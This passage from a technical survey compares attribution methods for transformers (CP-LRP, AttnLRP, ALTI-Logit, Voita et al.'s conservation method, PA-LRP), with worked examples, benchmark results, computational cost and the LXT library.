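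Arras and colleagues proved that these edits reproduce the LRP rules. For a product of an attention weight a and a value v, the derivative with respect to v is a times the derivative with respect to the product. Multiplying this by v gives the product's whole relevance, and the detached weight receives none because its derivative is zero. They also point out that early implementations, including the one by Ali and colleagues, applied no LRP rule to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. A complete implementation needs a third edit, which replaces each activation's derivative with g(x)/x from the first section.

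The 2022 paper does not discuss gated feed-forward blocks or expert routing. When Achtibat and colleagues ran CP-LRP on models with these components, they extended the same idea by holding the gating factor constant and sending all relevance through the other branch.

### A later derivation of the normalization rule

Holding the denominator constant restores conservation, but that alone is a weak reason to do it. Achtibat and colleagues kept the rule in their method and tried to derive it from deep Taylor decomposition, which explains each operation with a Taylor expansion around a chosen reference point. They had noted that expanding at the actual input leaves nearly all relevance in the constant term, so they expanded at zero.

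At zero, each output of the normalization has slope 1/√c with respect to its own coordinate and zero with respect to all others. All of the output's relevance therefore goes to that one coordinate, which gives the rule R(x_i) = R(y_i).

The expansion is a very poor approximation of the layer, though. With c = 10⁻⁶ the slope at zero is 1,000, while the layer leaves a vector with variance 1 at about the same size. The derivation puts this error into a bias term and then counts the bias as part of the coordinate's own share. The slope then cancels, so any other nonzero slope would have led to the same rule. The expansion contributes only the result that coordinates do not affect each other near zero, which holds because the denominator is practically constant there. Ali and colleagues had already assumed a constant denominator, so the derivation mostly restates the rule.

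A comparison with Integrated Gradients also shows that a reference of zero and conservation together do not determine the rule. With zero as the reference, this method averages the gradient along the straight line from zero to the input, then multiplies the average by the input. Its scores also sum to the output when the output at zero is zero. For c = 10⁻⁶, it assigns about 1.58 and 0.02 to the coordinates 1 and 7, nearly the reverse of 0.2 and 1.4.

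Integrated Gradients is not a better choice here, because its split depends on c, a constant that barely affects the prediction. A simpler argument for the rule is that normalization divides all coordinates by the same number, which preserves their proportions, so it is reasonable to preserve their shares of relevance too. However, the rule ignores how one coordinate reduces the others through the denominator.

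### The same linearization in ALTI-Logit

A year later, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, fixed the same two quantities in a method that runs forward instead of backward. Their method, ALTI-Logit, starts from the final vector of the residual stream at the predicting position, which is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks. The logit of a word w is the product of this vector with w's output weights U_w, so it splits into one term per block:

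logit_w = x⁰·U_w + Σ_l attention_l·U_w + Σ_l feedforward_l·U_w

With the attention weights and normalization factor fixed, each attention term splits further into one contribution per token. A token's vector passes through the normalization, value projection, attention weighting and output projection, all of which are then linear apart from biases.

These contributions belong to positions in the middle of the network, where each vector mixes several input tokens. ALTI-Logit traces them back to the input tokens much as attention rollout does, by multiplying matrices of mixing proportions whose rows sum to one. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which two intermediate vectors add 10 and 4 to a logit. If the word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, its contribution to the logit is 10 · 0.5 + 4 · 0.25 = 6.

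The tracing step improved agreement with grammatical evidence mainly when that evidence was far from the predicted word, for example when several words separate a verb from its subject. Arras and colleagues later found that the test had marked the wrong subject in some sentences, so the size of this improvement is uncertain.

ALTI-Logit computes how much each feed-forward block added to the logit but, unlike CP-LRP, does not trace that amount back to the input. Its token scores therefore sum to the logit only when the feed-forward terms are included. The method can score tokens and attention heads, but not individual neurons.

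### Tests on nine datasets

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation on a sentiment classifier for film reviews (SST-2) and on a model that classifies handwritten digits represented as graphs of image patches (MNIST). With both rules, the sum of the input relevances was close to the model's output. They attribute the remaining differences to biases, though the unmodified activation functions may also have contributed. With plain Gradient × Input, the sums differed greatly from the output, and on MNIST they were almost anticorrelated with it.

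Two perturbation tests on nine datasets measured faithfulness. Seven of the datasets contain text: two sets of film reviews, three of tweets and two of dialogue. The other two are MNIST and BACE, a set of molecules, some of which inhibit an enzyme. The text models used BERT embeddings, and the graph models were two-layer transformers.

The activation test starts from a sentence of placeholder tokens, or from an empty graph, and restores the inputs from most to least relevant. Its score, AUAC, is the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, and higher is better. The pruning test starts from the full input and removes tokens or nodes in order of absolute relevance, smallest first. Its score, AU-MSE, is the area under the curve of the squared change in the model's logits. Lower is better, because removing irrelevant inputs should barely change the logits.

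| Method | AUAC, SST-2 | AUAC, IMDB reviews | AUAC, BACE | AUAC, MNIST | AU-MSE, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .664 | .673 | .624 | .324 | 3.97 |
| Attention of the last layer | .712 | .708 | .620 | .862 | 2.56 |
| Attention rollout | .713 | .738 | .653 | .358 | 2.43 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | .821 | .872 | .675 | .426 | 2.26 |
| Gradient × Input | .847 | .920 | .646 | .942 | 2.10 |
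| Attention rule only | .855 | .911 | .645 | .942 | 2.02 |
| Normalization rule only | .907 | .935 | .702 | .947 | 1.78 |
| Both rules | .908 | .939 | .707 | .948 | 1.56 |

The two rules together gave the best result on all nine datasets in both tests, with most of the gain coming from the normalization rule. On SST-2, the normalization rule alone raises the AUAC from .847 to .907, and adding the attention rule raises it only to .908. Averaged over the nine datasets, Gradient × Input scores .728, the attention rule alone .737, the normalization rule alone .777 and both .783, so the normalization rule alone achieves almost nine tenths of the improvement.

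The attention rule matters more in the pruning test. Added to the normalization rule, it lowers the AU-MSE on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56. Used alone, it is less dependable, and in the activation test it does slightly worse than plain Gradient × Input on IMDB and BACE. These results are good evidence for holding the normalization factor constant but much weaker evidence for holding the attention weights constant, because the variant with only the normalization rule still sent the plain gradient through the softmax and came close to the full method. The experiment also had no variant that sent relevance through the softmax while conserving it.

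The results also show that conservation and faithfulness are only loosely related. On MNIST, plain Gradient × Input scored .942, against .948 for both rules, even though it violated conservation badly. A method can rank inputs almost correctly even when their scores add up to a total that is far off.

As a final application, Ali and colleagues took a publicly available sentiment model, DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, and computed the relevance of people's names to the difference between its positive and negative outputs. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Among individual names, "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed most strongly toward a positive verdict, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among those that pushed most strongly toward a negative one. They present this as a way to detect bias without writing artificial test sentences. The scores alone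 can't distinguish bias against a group from the reputations of particular people, since several of these names belong to well-known film-makers and politicians.

### Queries and keys receive nothing

The main objection to holding attention weights constant is that the query receives no relevance even when it affects the output. In the worked example, the head would have produced 0.5 instead of 1.25 if the query had been 0. Achtibat and colleagues argue that giving the query no relevance makes explanations less faithful and makes it impossible to explain features inside the query and key computations.

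Holding attention weights constant can also affect which input words an explanation highlights. Suppose a text gives the prices of a house and a car, and a question asks for the price of the car. If the word "car" acts only by directing a later attention head to the right number, the number gets all the relevance that passes through that head and "car" gets none. Similarly, a token whose value vector is zero may draw half of the attention, and so halve what every other token contributes, but it receives no relevance at that head.

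The reply comes from earlier work on LSTMs, recurrent networks that store information in memory cells. An LSTM multiplies each signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the signal gets through. This raises the same problem of how to split relevance between the factors of a product. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, give all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They argue that the LSTM's designers intended gates to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) calls this the "signal-take-all" rule. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) does the same and cites earlier evidence that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when the gates are included in the backward pass.

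This view treats an attention weight as a gate on the signal in a value vector. The query still influences the explanation, because a larger weight gives the token's value a larger share of the relevance. The explanation describes what information the head moved, but not why the head attended to it. Some methods for tracing circuits inside language models also hold attention weights and normalization factors constant.

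The 2019 chapter also has a mathematical argument, again from deep Taylor decomposition. It models the relevance of the product as

R = sigmoid(z_g) · tanh(z_s) · constant

where z_g is the input to the gate and z_s the input to the signal, and looks for the nearest point at which R is zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the only way to get there is to set z_s to zero, and the nearest such point leaves z_g as it was. Only the signal changes between this reference point and the actual input, so the signal receives everything.

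Attention weights never reach zero either, and the argument carries over to a single product of a weight and a value, but not to the weighted sum that a head computes. In the worked example, changing the query from ln 3 to −ln 2 gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and an output of 2/3 − 2/3 = 0, with both values unchanged. Someone who took this point as the reference could credit the entire output to the query. The mathematical argument for the constant-attention rule therefore depends on first splitting the sum into separate products.

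The rule also has practical advantages, because sending relevance through the softmax adds computation and, in vision transformers, noise. Achtibat and colleagues themselves recommend bypassing the softmax in standard vision transformers when efficiency matters, because they found that it made very little difference to faithfulness in those models.

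## The third view: pass relevance through the softmax to queries and keys

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues presented at ICML in 2024, also gives relevance to the queries and keys that CP-LRP leaves out. A transformer computes its attention weights from the input, so an explanation that skips this step is incomplete. In the earlier example of a text with two prices, AttnLRP can give the word "car" relevance for directing the head to the right number.

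Relevance has to pass through the product AV, the softmax and the product QKᵀ to reach the queries and keys. AttnLRP derives a rule for each from the same linear approximation.

### A linear approximation with a remainder

Let f_j(x) be one output of an operation with inputs x_i. Achtibat and colleagues approximate it at the actual input and collect everything that the approximation misses in a remainder b̃_j:

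f_j(x) = Σ_i J_ji·x_i + b̃_j

Here J_ji is the derivative of output j with respect to input i. Each input then receives relevance in proportion to its term in the sum:

R_i = Σ_j J_ji·x_i / f_j(x) · R_j

This is the propagation form of Gradient × Input from the first section. In AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues also decide, for each operation, what share of the relevance belongs to b̃_j. If the operation returns zero when all its inputs are zero, as a product does, they see no reason for a bias and give the remainder back to the inputs. The softmax returns 1/N for N zero inputs, so they treat its remainder as a real bias that keeps its share of the relevance.

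### Splitting a product equally

For y = a·b, the terms for a and b both equal y. They sum to 2y, which makes the remainder −y. If a and b share this remainder equally, each ends up with half of the product's relevance:

R(a) = R(b) = R(y)/2

Dropping the remainder and rescaling the two terms gives the same result. With N factors, each receives 1/N of the relevance. For a = 3 and b = 2, each factor gets 3 of the product's 6. LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, gives all the relevance to the other factor if one factor is a constant, such as the scaling by 1/√d.

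Achtibat and colleagues also derive the equal split from Shapley values, a concept from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. If an absent factor counts as zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is added, and that factor gets the whole 6. Each factor comes last in half of the orders, so each gets 3 on average.

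The Taylor expansion does not require an equal division of the remainder, and the Shapley argument depends on what value an "absent" factor takes. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. In the worked example, a query of zero would give each token a weight of 0.5, which is arguably a more natural meaning of "absent" for an attention weight. With reference values of 0.5 for the weight and zero for the value, the Shapley split of 0.75 · 2 = 1.5 gives 0.25 to the weight and 1.25 to the value, instead of 0.75 to each. The equal split is therefore a reasonable convention that treats both factors alike, but it is not mathematically required. Arras and colleagues point out that researchers had already used a similar rule for customized LSTMs, so this rule has precedents, as does giving everything to the signal.

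### The rule for matrix products

Each entry of O = AV is a sum of products, O_jp = Σ_i A_ji·V_ip, where p numbers the coordinates of a value vector. AttnLRP first applies the epsilon rule to the sum and then splits each term equally between its two factors. An attention weight occurs in one term for every coordinate p, so its relevance is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji·V_ip / (2·O_jp + ε) · R(O_jp)

A coordinate of a value vector occurs in one term for every token j that attends to it:

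R(V_ip) = Σ_j A_ji·V_ip / (2·O_jp + ε) · R(O_jp)

The 2 in the denominator prevents the doubling that the plain epsilon rule causes. The values receive half the relevance that CP-LRP would give them, and their ranking within the head stays the same. The rule for QKᵀ has the same form, with queries and keys in place of weights and values.

In the worked example, the head's output of 1.25 is the sum of 1.5 from the first token and −0.25 from the second. The rule gives 0.75 and −0.125 to the two attention weights and the same amounts to the two values. The weights' total relevance is 0.625, which has to pass through the softmax.

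### The softmax rule

Take one row of the attention matrix and write s_i for its logits and A_i for its weights. The derivatives of the softmax are

∂A_i/∂s_i = A_i·(1 − A_i)  and  ∂A_k/∂s_i = −A_k·A_i for k ≠ i

Put into the linear approximation, these derivatives give logit i a relevance of s_i·(1 − A_i)·R(A_i) from its own weight and −s_i·A_i·R(A_k) from every other weight. The sum is the AttnLRP rule for the softmax:

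R(s_i) = s_i·(R(A_i) − A_i·Σ_k R(A_k))

The division by each weight has cancelled out, so the rule stays stable even when a weight is tiny.

The bracket compares the relevance of a weight with its proportional share of the row's total relevance. If all value vectors are equal, every weight has exactly its proportional share, so every bracket is zero. This is sensible because the head would produce the same output wherever it attended, so the query and keys should receive no relevance.

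In the worked example, the first logit receives relevance of 1.099 · (0.75 − 0.75 · 0.625) ≈ 0.309. The second logit receives none because it is zero. The softmax therefore passes 0.309 of the weights' total relevance of 0.625 to the logits, and the bias absorbs the other 0.316. Achtibat and colleagues count the absorbed part as preserved in the bias rather than lost. The query and the first key each receive half of the 0.309, or about 0.154.

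Plain Gradient × Input gave 1.25 to the values and 0.618 each to the query and the first key. For a single head, AttnLRP gives the values half as much relevance as Gradient × Input does, and the queries and keys a quarter as much. AttnLRP halves relevance at each product, and relevance passes through one product to reach a value and two to reach a query or key. Both methods propagate relevance through the softmax in the same way.

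The rule therefore has the same weakness as gradients. When a head puts almost all its attention on one token, the softmax is saturated and its derivatives are close to zero. If the query in the worked example rises from ln 3 to ln 99, or about 4.6, the weights become 0.99 and 0.01 and the output rises to 1.97. A query of zero would still give an output of 0.5, so the query now changes the output more than before, yet its relevance falls from 0.154 to 0.034. Similarly, in the example with two prices, if "car" makes the head attend almost entirely to the right number, "car" gets very little relevance at that head under AttnLRP too.

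Achtibat and colleagues note that, despite this saturation, relevance can still flow through the values inside an attention head, as in CP-LRP. A softmax at the model's output has no such second path, so they suggest dividing its logits by a temperature above 1 to flatten the distribution. They did not test this because they always started propagation from the logits.

A noise-reducing version of the softmax rule, also tried in vision transformers, keeps only the positive terms of the linear approximation. It takes more computation because the terms no longer reduce to one sum per row.

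### Gated layers, expert routers and grouped queries

The product and softmax rules also cover newer feed-forward designs. In LLaMa 2's gated block, SiLU(W_1·x) ⊙ W_2·x, each branch receives half of the relevance. The SiLU branch's half passes through the activation unchanged, and the epsilon rule then propagates both halves through W_1 and W_2 back to x, where they add up. Plain Gradient × Input would assign too much relevance. For example, where a coordinate of W_1·x is 1, it would assign 1.27 times the product's relevance to the SiLU branch and 1.00 times to the other, 2.27 times in total.

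In Mixtral 8x7b, a mixture-of-experts model, the router weights the outputs of the chosen feed-forward blocks, or experts:

Σ_i softmax(TopK(W_g·x))_i · FFN_i(x)

The epsilon rule divides the relevance among the chosen experts in proportion to what each added to the output. Half of each expert's share then goes to its feed-forward block and half to its router weight. Relevance continues from the router weights through the softmax rule and W_g to the token's vector. The token can receive relevance for how much more weight the router gave one chosen expert than another. An expert that narrowly missed selection receives no relevance, because its score had no influence on the output.

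To measure how much each of these components matters, Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP rules everywhere and replaced them step by step. On Mixtral, they used reading questions whose answer is a passage in the text and counted how often the most relevant token was in that passage. On LLaMa 2, they used the perturbation score from the first section for next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles.

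| Rules in use | Mixtral 8x7b, share of questions | LLaMa 2-7b, perturbation score |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP everywhere | 0.50 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 0.70 | 9.49 |
| AttnLRP in gated feed-forward blocks too | 0.78 | 10.93 |
| AttnLRP in routers too | 0.96 | no routers |

More than half of the total gain on Mixtral comes after the attention step, from gated blocks and routers. Comparing AttnLRP with CP-LRP overall on such a model therefore does not isolate the effect of passing relevance to queries and keys. Each gain's size may also depend on the order in which the rules were replaced, and the Mixtral score rests on the assumption that the model relied on the marked passage.

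Llama 3 models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The 2024 paper has no rule for this, but none is needed because when one quantity feeds several operations, LRP adds up the relevance that comes back from each. If four query heads each return 0.2 to the same key, the key receives 0.8.

### A backward pass through one block

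A LLaMA-type block first adds the output of attention to the residual stream and then the output of the gated feed-forward block:

h = x + W_O·attention(RMSNorm(x))

y = h + W_3·(SiLU(W_1·n) ⊙ W_2·n),  where n = RMSNorm(h)

The backward pass starts from the logit of the predicted word, at the last token's position. The epsilon rule propagates the logit's value back through the output matrix, and relevance passes unchanged through the final normalization. The last block then receives relevance only at this position.

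At the second residual connection, the epsilon rule splits the relevance of each coordinate of y in proportion to the two summands. One part goes directly to h. The other passes through W_3 under the epsilon rule, divides equally between the two branches, and goes back through W_1 and W_2 to n. The normalization passes it on to h, where the two parts are added. LLaMA's linear layers have no biases, so the feed-forward block conserves relevance apart from the effect of ε.

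The first residual connection splits the relevance of h between x and the attention output. The epsilon rule propagates the attention output's share through W_O to the individual heads. In each head, half of the relevance goes to the value vectors of the tokens that the last token attended to, and the other half goes to the attention weights. The relevance left after the softmax rule is split equally between the last token's query and the other tokens' keys. Tokens hidden by the causal mask have a weight of zero and receive no relevance.

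Finally, the epsilon rule propagates the relevance of the queries, keys and values back through W_Q, W_K and W_V. The three results add up at each token's normalized vector. Their sum passes unchanged through the normalization to x, where it is added to the relevance from the residual connection. Several tokens now have relevance, and the same steps repeat in each block below, down to the input embeddings.

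To see where the relevance ends up, suppose h has the value 5, with 3.75 from the residual stream and 1.25 from the head in the worked example, and a relevance of 5 has arrived at h. A third token supplies the query. We leave out the projections and the normalization because they only pass relevance along.

| Recipient | Residual connection | Values | Query and keys | Total, AttnLRP | Total, CP-LRP |
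|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token that supplies the query | 3.75 | – | 0.154 | 3.904 | 3.75 |
| Token 1 | – | 0.75 | 0.154 | 0.904 | 1.50 |
| Token 2 | – | −0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| Softmax bias | – | – | – | 0.316 | – |

The softmax absorbs about half of the relevance that enters it, but this is only 6% of the block's total because most of the relevance bypasses the head through the residual connection. The first token loses 40% of its CP-LRP score, and only about a quarter of this loss goes to the query.

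### Computational cost

AttnLRP's single backward pass goes through every layer, so it also gives the relevance of every neuron. One-at-a-time perturbation needs a forward pass for each token, plus further runs for each hidden layer.

| Method | Computation, in units of one forward pass | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with checkpointing | constant | grows with the square root of the number of layers |
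| One-at-a-time perturbation | grows with the number of tokens | constant |

The backward pass uses a lot of memory because it reuses the intermediate results of every layer. Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some of these results and recomputing the others during the backward pass, which requires a second forward pass. In a model with 64 layers, for example, one can store the result of every eighth layer and recompute eight layers at a time, so at most about 16 layers' results are in memory instead of 64. The text of the 2024 paper describes the growth in memory as logarithmic, but its table and the documentation of LXT give the square root, which also fits the two forward passes and one backward pass that Achtibat and colleagues describe.

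The AttnLRP paper benchmarked one-at-a-time perturbation and AttnLRP on LLaMa 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using four A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each and texts of 32 to 4,096 tokens. At the longest length, perturbation takes 4,096 forward passes, whereas AttnLRP with checkpointing takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The paper reports run time, energy use and peak memory only as curves. Gradient-weighted rollout was in the same range as AttnLRP.

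Achtibat and colleagues estimated energy use rather than measuring it, assuming an average draw of 130 watts per GPU and a price of $0.16 per kilowatt-hour. At those values, an hour on all four GPUs costs about 8 cents, so the cost curves are the run times multiplied by a constant.

Perturbation needed less memory than AttnLRP. It could explain the 70-billion-parameter model at the full 4,096 tokens, while AttnLRP exceeded the available 160 GB on longer texts even with checkpointing. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights alone occupy about 140 GB, which left little room for intermediate results. The benchmark also excluded FlashAttention, a memory-saving way to compute attention, because the methods needed access to the attention weights.

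Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad take more computation than AttnLRP because they average gradients over several altered inputs, 20 in this study. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, can take even more computation than one-at-a-time perturbation. It used 2,000 altered versions of each image to score only about 100 segments, and Achtibat and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding for large language models.

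### AttnLRP as modified Gradient × Input

The original implementation replaced PyTorch's backward computation in every layer with explicit relevance formulas. Arras and colleagues showed in 2025 that a few edits to the forward computation are enough, as with CP-LRP. For a product of a and b, they write

y = 0.5·a·b + detach(0.5·a·b)

The value of y is unchanged, but gradients flow only through the first half. The derivative with respect to a becomes 0.5·b times the derivative with respect to y. Multiplying this by a gives half of the product's relevance, as the equal split requires. The softmax needs no edit, since its rule is already Gradient × Input. The edits for normalization and activation functions are the same as in CP-LRP.

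For attention, LXT halves the gradients of the query, the key and the head's output, and uses PyTorch's built-in attention function for everything in between. The gradient reaching the values is therefore halved once and the gradients reaching the queries and keys are halved twice, which reproduces the factors of one half and one quarter from the worked example. Because the edits are all outside the attention function, the code no longer has to handle the attention matrix. The original reason for excluding memory-saving attention from the benchmark therefore no longer applies.

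Arras and colleagues timed the two implementations on 1,000 sentences with two types of GPU. The modified Gradient × Input version was 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast on BERT and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

### The LXT library

LXT, short for "LRP eXplains Transformers", contains both implementations. Its developers recommend the Gradient × Input version for most users and keep the explicit one mainly for understanding the mathematics, according to the project page for version 2.1, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers*. To explain a prediction, a user patches the model's code with one function call, runs the model, starts the backward pass from the chosen logit, and multiplies the input embeddings by their gradients. Multiplying any hidden layer's activations by their gradients gives the relevance at that layer.

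LXT supports LLaMA 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Support for Qwen 3 is experimental, and the developers warn that its relevance is skewed toward the first token. The project page does not list Mixtral 8x7b or T5, but the older implementation includes modified model code for both, as described in LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version*.

According to LXT's *Quickstart*, GPT-2 produces mostly negative logits, which can reverse the signs in a heatmap, especially for short prompts. The sign of a single logit has no meaning, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The developers therefore start the backward pass with a gradient of 1 for the chosen word and −1/N for each of the others, where N is the vocabulary size. The resulting heatmap explains roughly how far the chosen logit lies above the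 average. They say this works well but have not benchmarked it. They also offer CP-LRP as an alternative, which Arras and colleagues recommend for GPT-2. Vision transformers need the gamma rule, which LXT does not implement itself, so users have to combine LXT with another library, zennit, and tune γ by hand.

Signed scores can help explain a model's mistakes. In one of the library's examples, a BERT grammar classifier wrongly accepts a sentence containing "they has". The word "has" receives negative relevance, which suggests that the error counted against the sentence, but too little to change the result.

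The code is free to download, but according to the licence notice, LRP is a patented technology that people may use free of charge only for personal and scientific purposes.

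## Whether relevance may be lost: biases, the softmax and positional encodings

In both CP-LRP and AttnLRP, some relevance never reaches an input. In CP-LRP, it stays mainly with the biases of linear layers. In AttnLRP, the softmax also absorbs some, which in the worked example was 0.316 of the 0.625 that entered it. One view is that a better rule should prevent this loss. The other is that part of the output does not come from the inputs, so they should receive no relevance for it.

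### A strict version for machine translation

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, needed exact totals. A translation model writes one word at a time, and each new word depends on the source sentence and on the words already written, called the prefix. They wanted to know what proportion of each prediction came from each. This requires the relevance scores to add up to a fixed total, which they set to 1:

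R(source) + R(prefix) = 1

The decoder receives information from the source sentence through cross-attention, so each decoder layer passes some relevance back to the source. The source's share is the sum of these amounts.

In linear layers, Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions, as Chefer and colleagues later did. For the softmax, layer normalization and residual connections, they used a Taylor expansion with zero as the reference point. With n inputs, the contribution of input i to output j is

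z_ij = f_j(0)/n + ∂f_j/∂x_i · x_i

where the derivative is the one at the actual input. The inputs share the constant term f_j(0) equally. Relevance then follows the positive contributions:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij⁺ / (Σ_k z_kj⁺) · R_j

The shares for each output sum to one, so all of its relevance is passed on. In the worked example, the softmax returns 0.5 for each token when both logits are zero, and splitting this value equally gives each logit a starting contribution of 0.25. For the first attention weight, the derivative term adds 0.206 to the first logit's contribution and nothing to the second's. The first logit therefore gets 65% of this weight's relevance, and the second gets 35% even though it is zero.

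Voita and colleagues applied the method to English–French translation models and averaged the results over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source's share of relevance fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. When they replaced the prefix with part of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share fell at every position, even after a single wrong word. This fits earlier reports that translation models can ignore the source and produce fluent but unrelated text. The drop was smallest with minimum risk training, which scores whole candidate translations and so exposes the model to its own mistakes.

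In models trained on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, the source's share was generally higher and more concentrated on a few words when there was more data. During training, the share first fell, then rose, and then changed little. After about 20,000 batches, the set of relevant words was already close to final.

These comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages. Voita and colleagues chose the positive-only rule after looking at heatmaps, because giving equal weight to negative contributions produced patterns they considered unreasonable. Achtibat and colleagues note that this rule, like the epsilon rule, doubles the total relevance in products such as AV. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 would not undo this, because relevance that bypasses attention through a residual connection does not double. All of the source's relevance passes through cross-attention,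 so the doubling could shift the balance between source and prefix.

### How strict conservation can inflate scores

When a logit near zero receives relevance, the epsilon rule divides by that logit at the next step. Suppose the second logit is 0.001, the sum of two query–key contributions of 3 and −2.999. If the attention weights have the relevance that AttnLRP gives them, 0.75 and −0.125, the second logit receives about 0.16. The two contributions then receive

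0.16 · 3/0.001 = 480  and  0.16 · (−2.999)/0.001 = −479.84

The total is still 0.16, but the two scores are 3,000 times too large to be useful. Five such steps in a row would inflate relevance more than 10¹⁵-fold.

Achtibat and colleagues observed scores of this size in LLaMa 2-7b. They gave the model a passage about Mount Everest, asked how high an expedition had climbed in 1922, and explained the digit that followed "8," in the answer. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the scores lay between −4 and 4. They then changed only AttnLRP's softmax rule, first to equal sharing of the remainder and then to the identity rule. Both changes produced scores as large as about ±10¹⁵ and heatmaps that looked like random noise. They computed in bfloat16, a number format with eight significant binary digits. Near 10¹⁵, neighbouring numbers in this format are about 4 trillion apart, so adding up the scores could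 not recover a logit, and conservation has no practical value at this scale.

AttnLRP avoids the problem because its softmax rule multiplies each logit's relevance by the logit. In the example, the second logit receives 0.001 · (−0.28). The next step divides by 0.001, which cancels that factor, so the two contributions receive about −0.84 and 0.84.

A third strict option is to leave out the constant term and divide by the sum of the derivative terms alone, but this can reverse signs. In the worked example, the second attention weight has only one nonzero term, −0.206, which comes from the first logit. It is negative because raising that logit lowers the weight. Dividing −0.206 by itself gives 1, so the first logit gets all of the weight's relevance, as if it had raised the weight.

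The Everest example doesn't test the full method of Voita and colleagues. With contributions of 3 and −2.999, their positive-only rule would divide by 3 instead of 0.001 and give the whole 0.16 to the first contribution. Their layer-normalization rule depends even more on dividing by only the positive terms. Apart from the learned offset, the rule's constant term is zero and its derivative terms almost cancel, so dividing by their signed sum would fail at every normalization layer. Achtibat and colleagues left the full method out of their main comparison because preliminary experiments were unstable, but they published no figures for it. So the evidence of instability is good for strict softmax rules combined with the epsilon rule, but weaker for Voita and colleagues' original translation method.

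### The softmax's built-in bias

Achtibat and colleagues justify the relevance that the softmax keeps by its output of 1/N at zero input, which they treat as a built-in bias. This argument covers only part of the amount. With equal weights, the head in the worked example would output 0.5. Under AttnLRP's equal split, half of this, 0.25, belongs to the weights, and it is reasonable to assign it to the built-in bias. The other 0.066 is the error of the linear approximation, which AttnLRP puts in the same term. The error grows when attention is sharper:

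| | Query = ln 3, weights 0.75 and 0.25 | Query = ln 99, weights 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance entering the softmax | 0.625 | 0.985 |
| Passed on to the logits | 0.309 | 0.068 |
| Kept because of the 1/N at zero input | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kept because of approximation error | 0.066 | 0.667 |

With the sharper query, most of the absorbed relevance has nothing to do with the 1/N.

Averaging the derivatives along the line from zero logits to the actual ones, as Integrated Gradients does, would remove the error and keep their argument. The logits would then receive 0.375 and 0.735 in the two cases, and the bias would keep exactly 0.25. A logit of zero would still receive no relevance, so this rule would avoid the instability described above. However, it would need several derivative computations per softmax, and Achtibat and colleagues did not test it.

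*LibraGrad* (2024) proposes a standard that fits this distinction. The contributions of the inputs and biases must sum exactly to the output. By this standard, an identifiable bias may hold relevance, but approximation error should not.

### What a user loses when the sum is off

Methods such as LRP redistribute the logit because, as Arras and colleagues note, it is directly related to the prediction. If a word scores 2 and the logit is 10, the word accounts for a fifth of the logit only if all scores add up to 10. If a translation model's source scores 0.5 and the prefix scores 0.3, out of a total of 1, then 0.2 is missing. If the missing part belongs to the inputs, the source's true share could be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

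The missing part can also have the opposite sign to the relevance that enters the softmax. Swapping the two values in the worked example makes the head output −0.25 and gives the attention weights a total relevance of −0.125. The softmax rule gives −0.309 to the logits, which leaves +0.184 in the bias. The logits therefore receive more negative relevance than entered the softmax, and the input scores can add up to more than the output as well as less.

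Debugging also becomes harder, because the usual check of setting all biases to zero cannot switch off the softmax's built-in bias.

Losing relevance matters less to a user who only wants to know which words matter most. Perturbation curves also depend only on the order of the scores. That order can still change if some heads absorb a larger fraction of relevance than others, because tokens that act through those heads then receive less. The simplest remedy is to report the bias as a separate recipient of relevance.

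### Positional encodings as part of the input

Transformers have another component that can take relevance without being a word or a patch. Attention by itself ignores word order, so models add information about each token's position, called a positional encoding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier LRP methods discarded the relevance of these encodings. Their method, PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), which Bakish and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, redefines the input as pairs of a token and its positions:

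(E_i, (P_i,1, …, P_i,K))

E_i is the embedding of token i, and P_i,k is the token's positional information in layer k of K. Each P_i,k is a sink, where relevance stops. The token's final score is the sum of all positive relevance in E_i and the token's sinks.

How relevance reaches a sink depends on the type of encoding. With a learned encoding, the model stores a vector for every position and adds it to the token's embedding at the input. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of the sum z_i = E_i + P_i:

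R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i + ε) · R(z_i)

If a coordinate is 3 in the embedding and 1 in the position vector, and their sum has a relevance of 2, the embedding gets 1.5 and the position vector gets 0.5. Sinusoidal encodings use fixed sine and cosine values instead of learned vectors. PA-LRP treats these values as a stored table and applies the same proportional rule, so it does not have to propagate relevance through the sine function.

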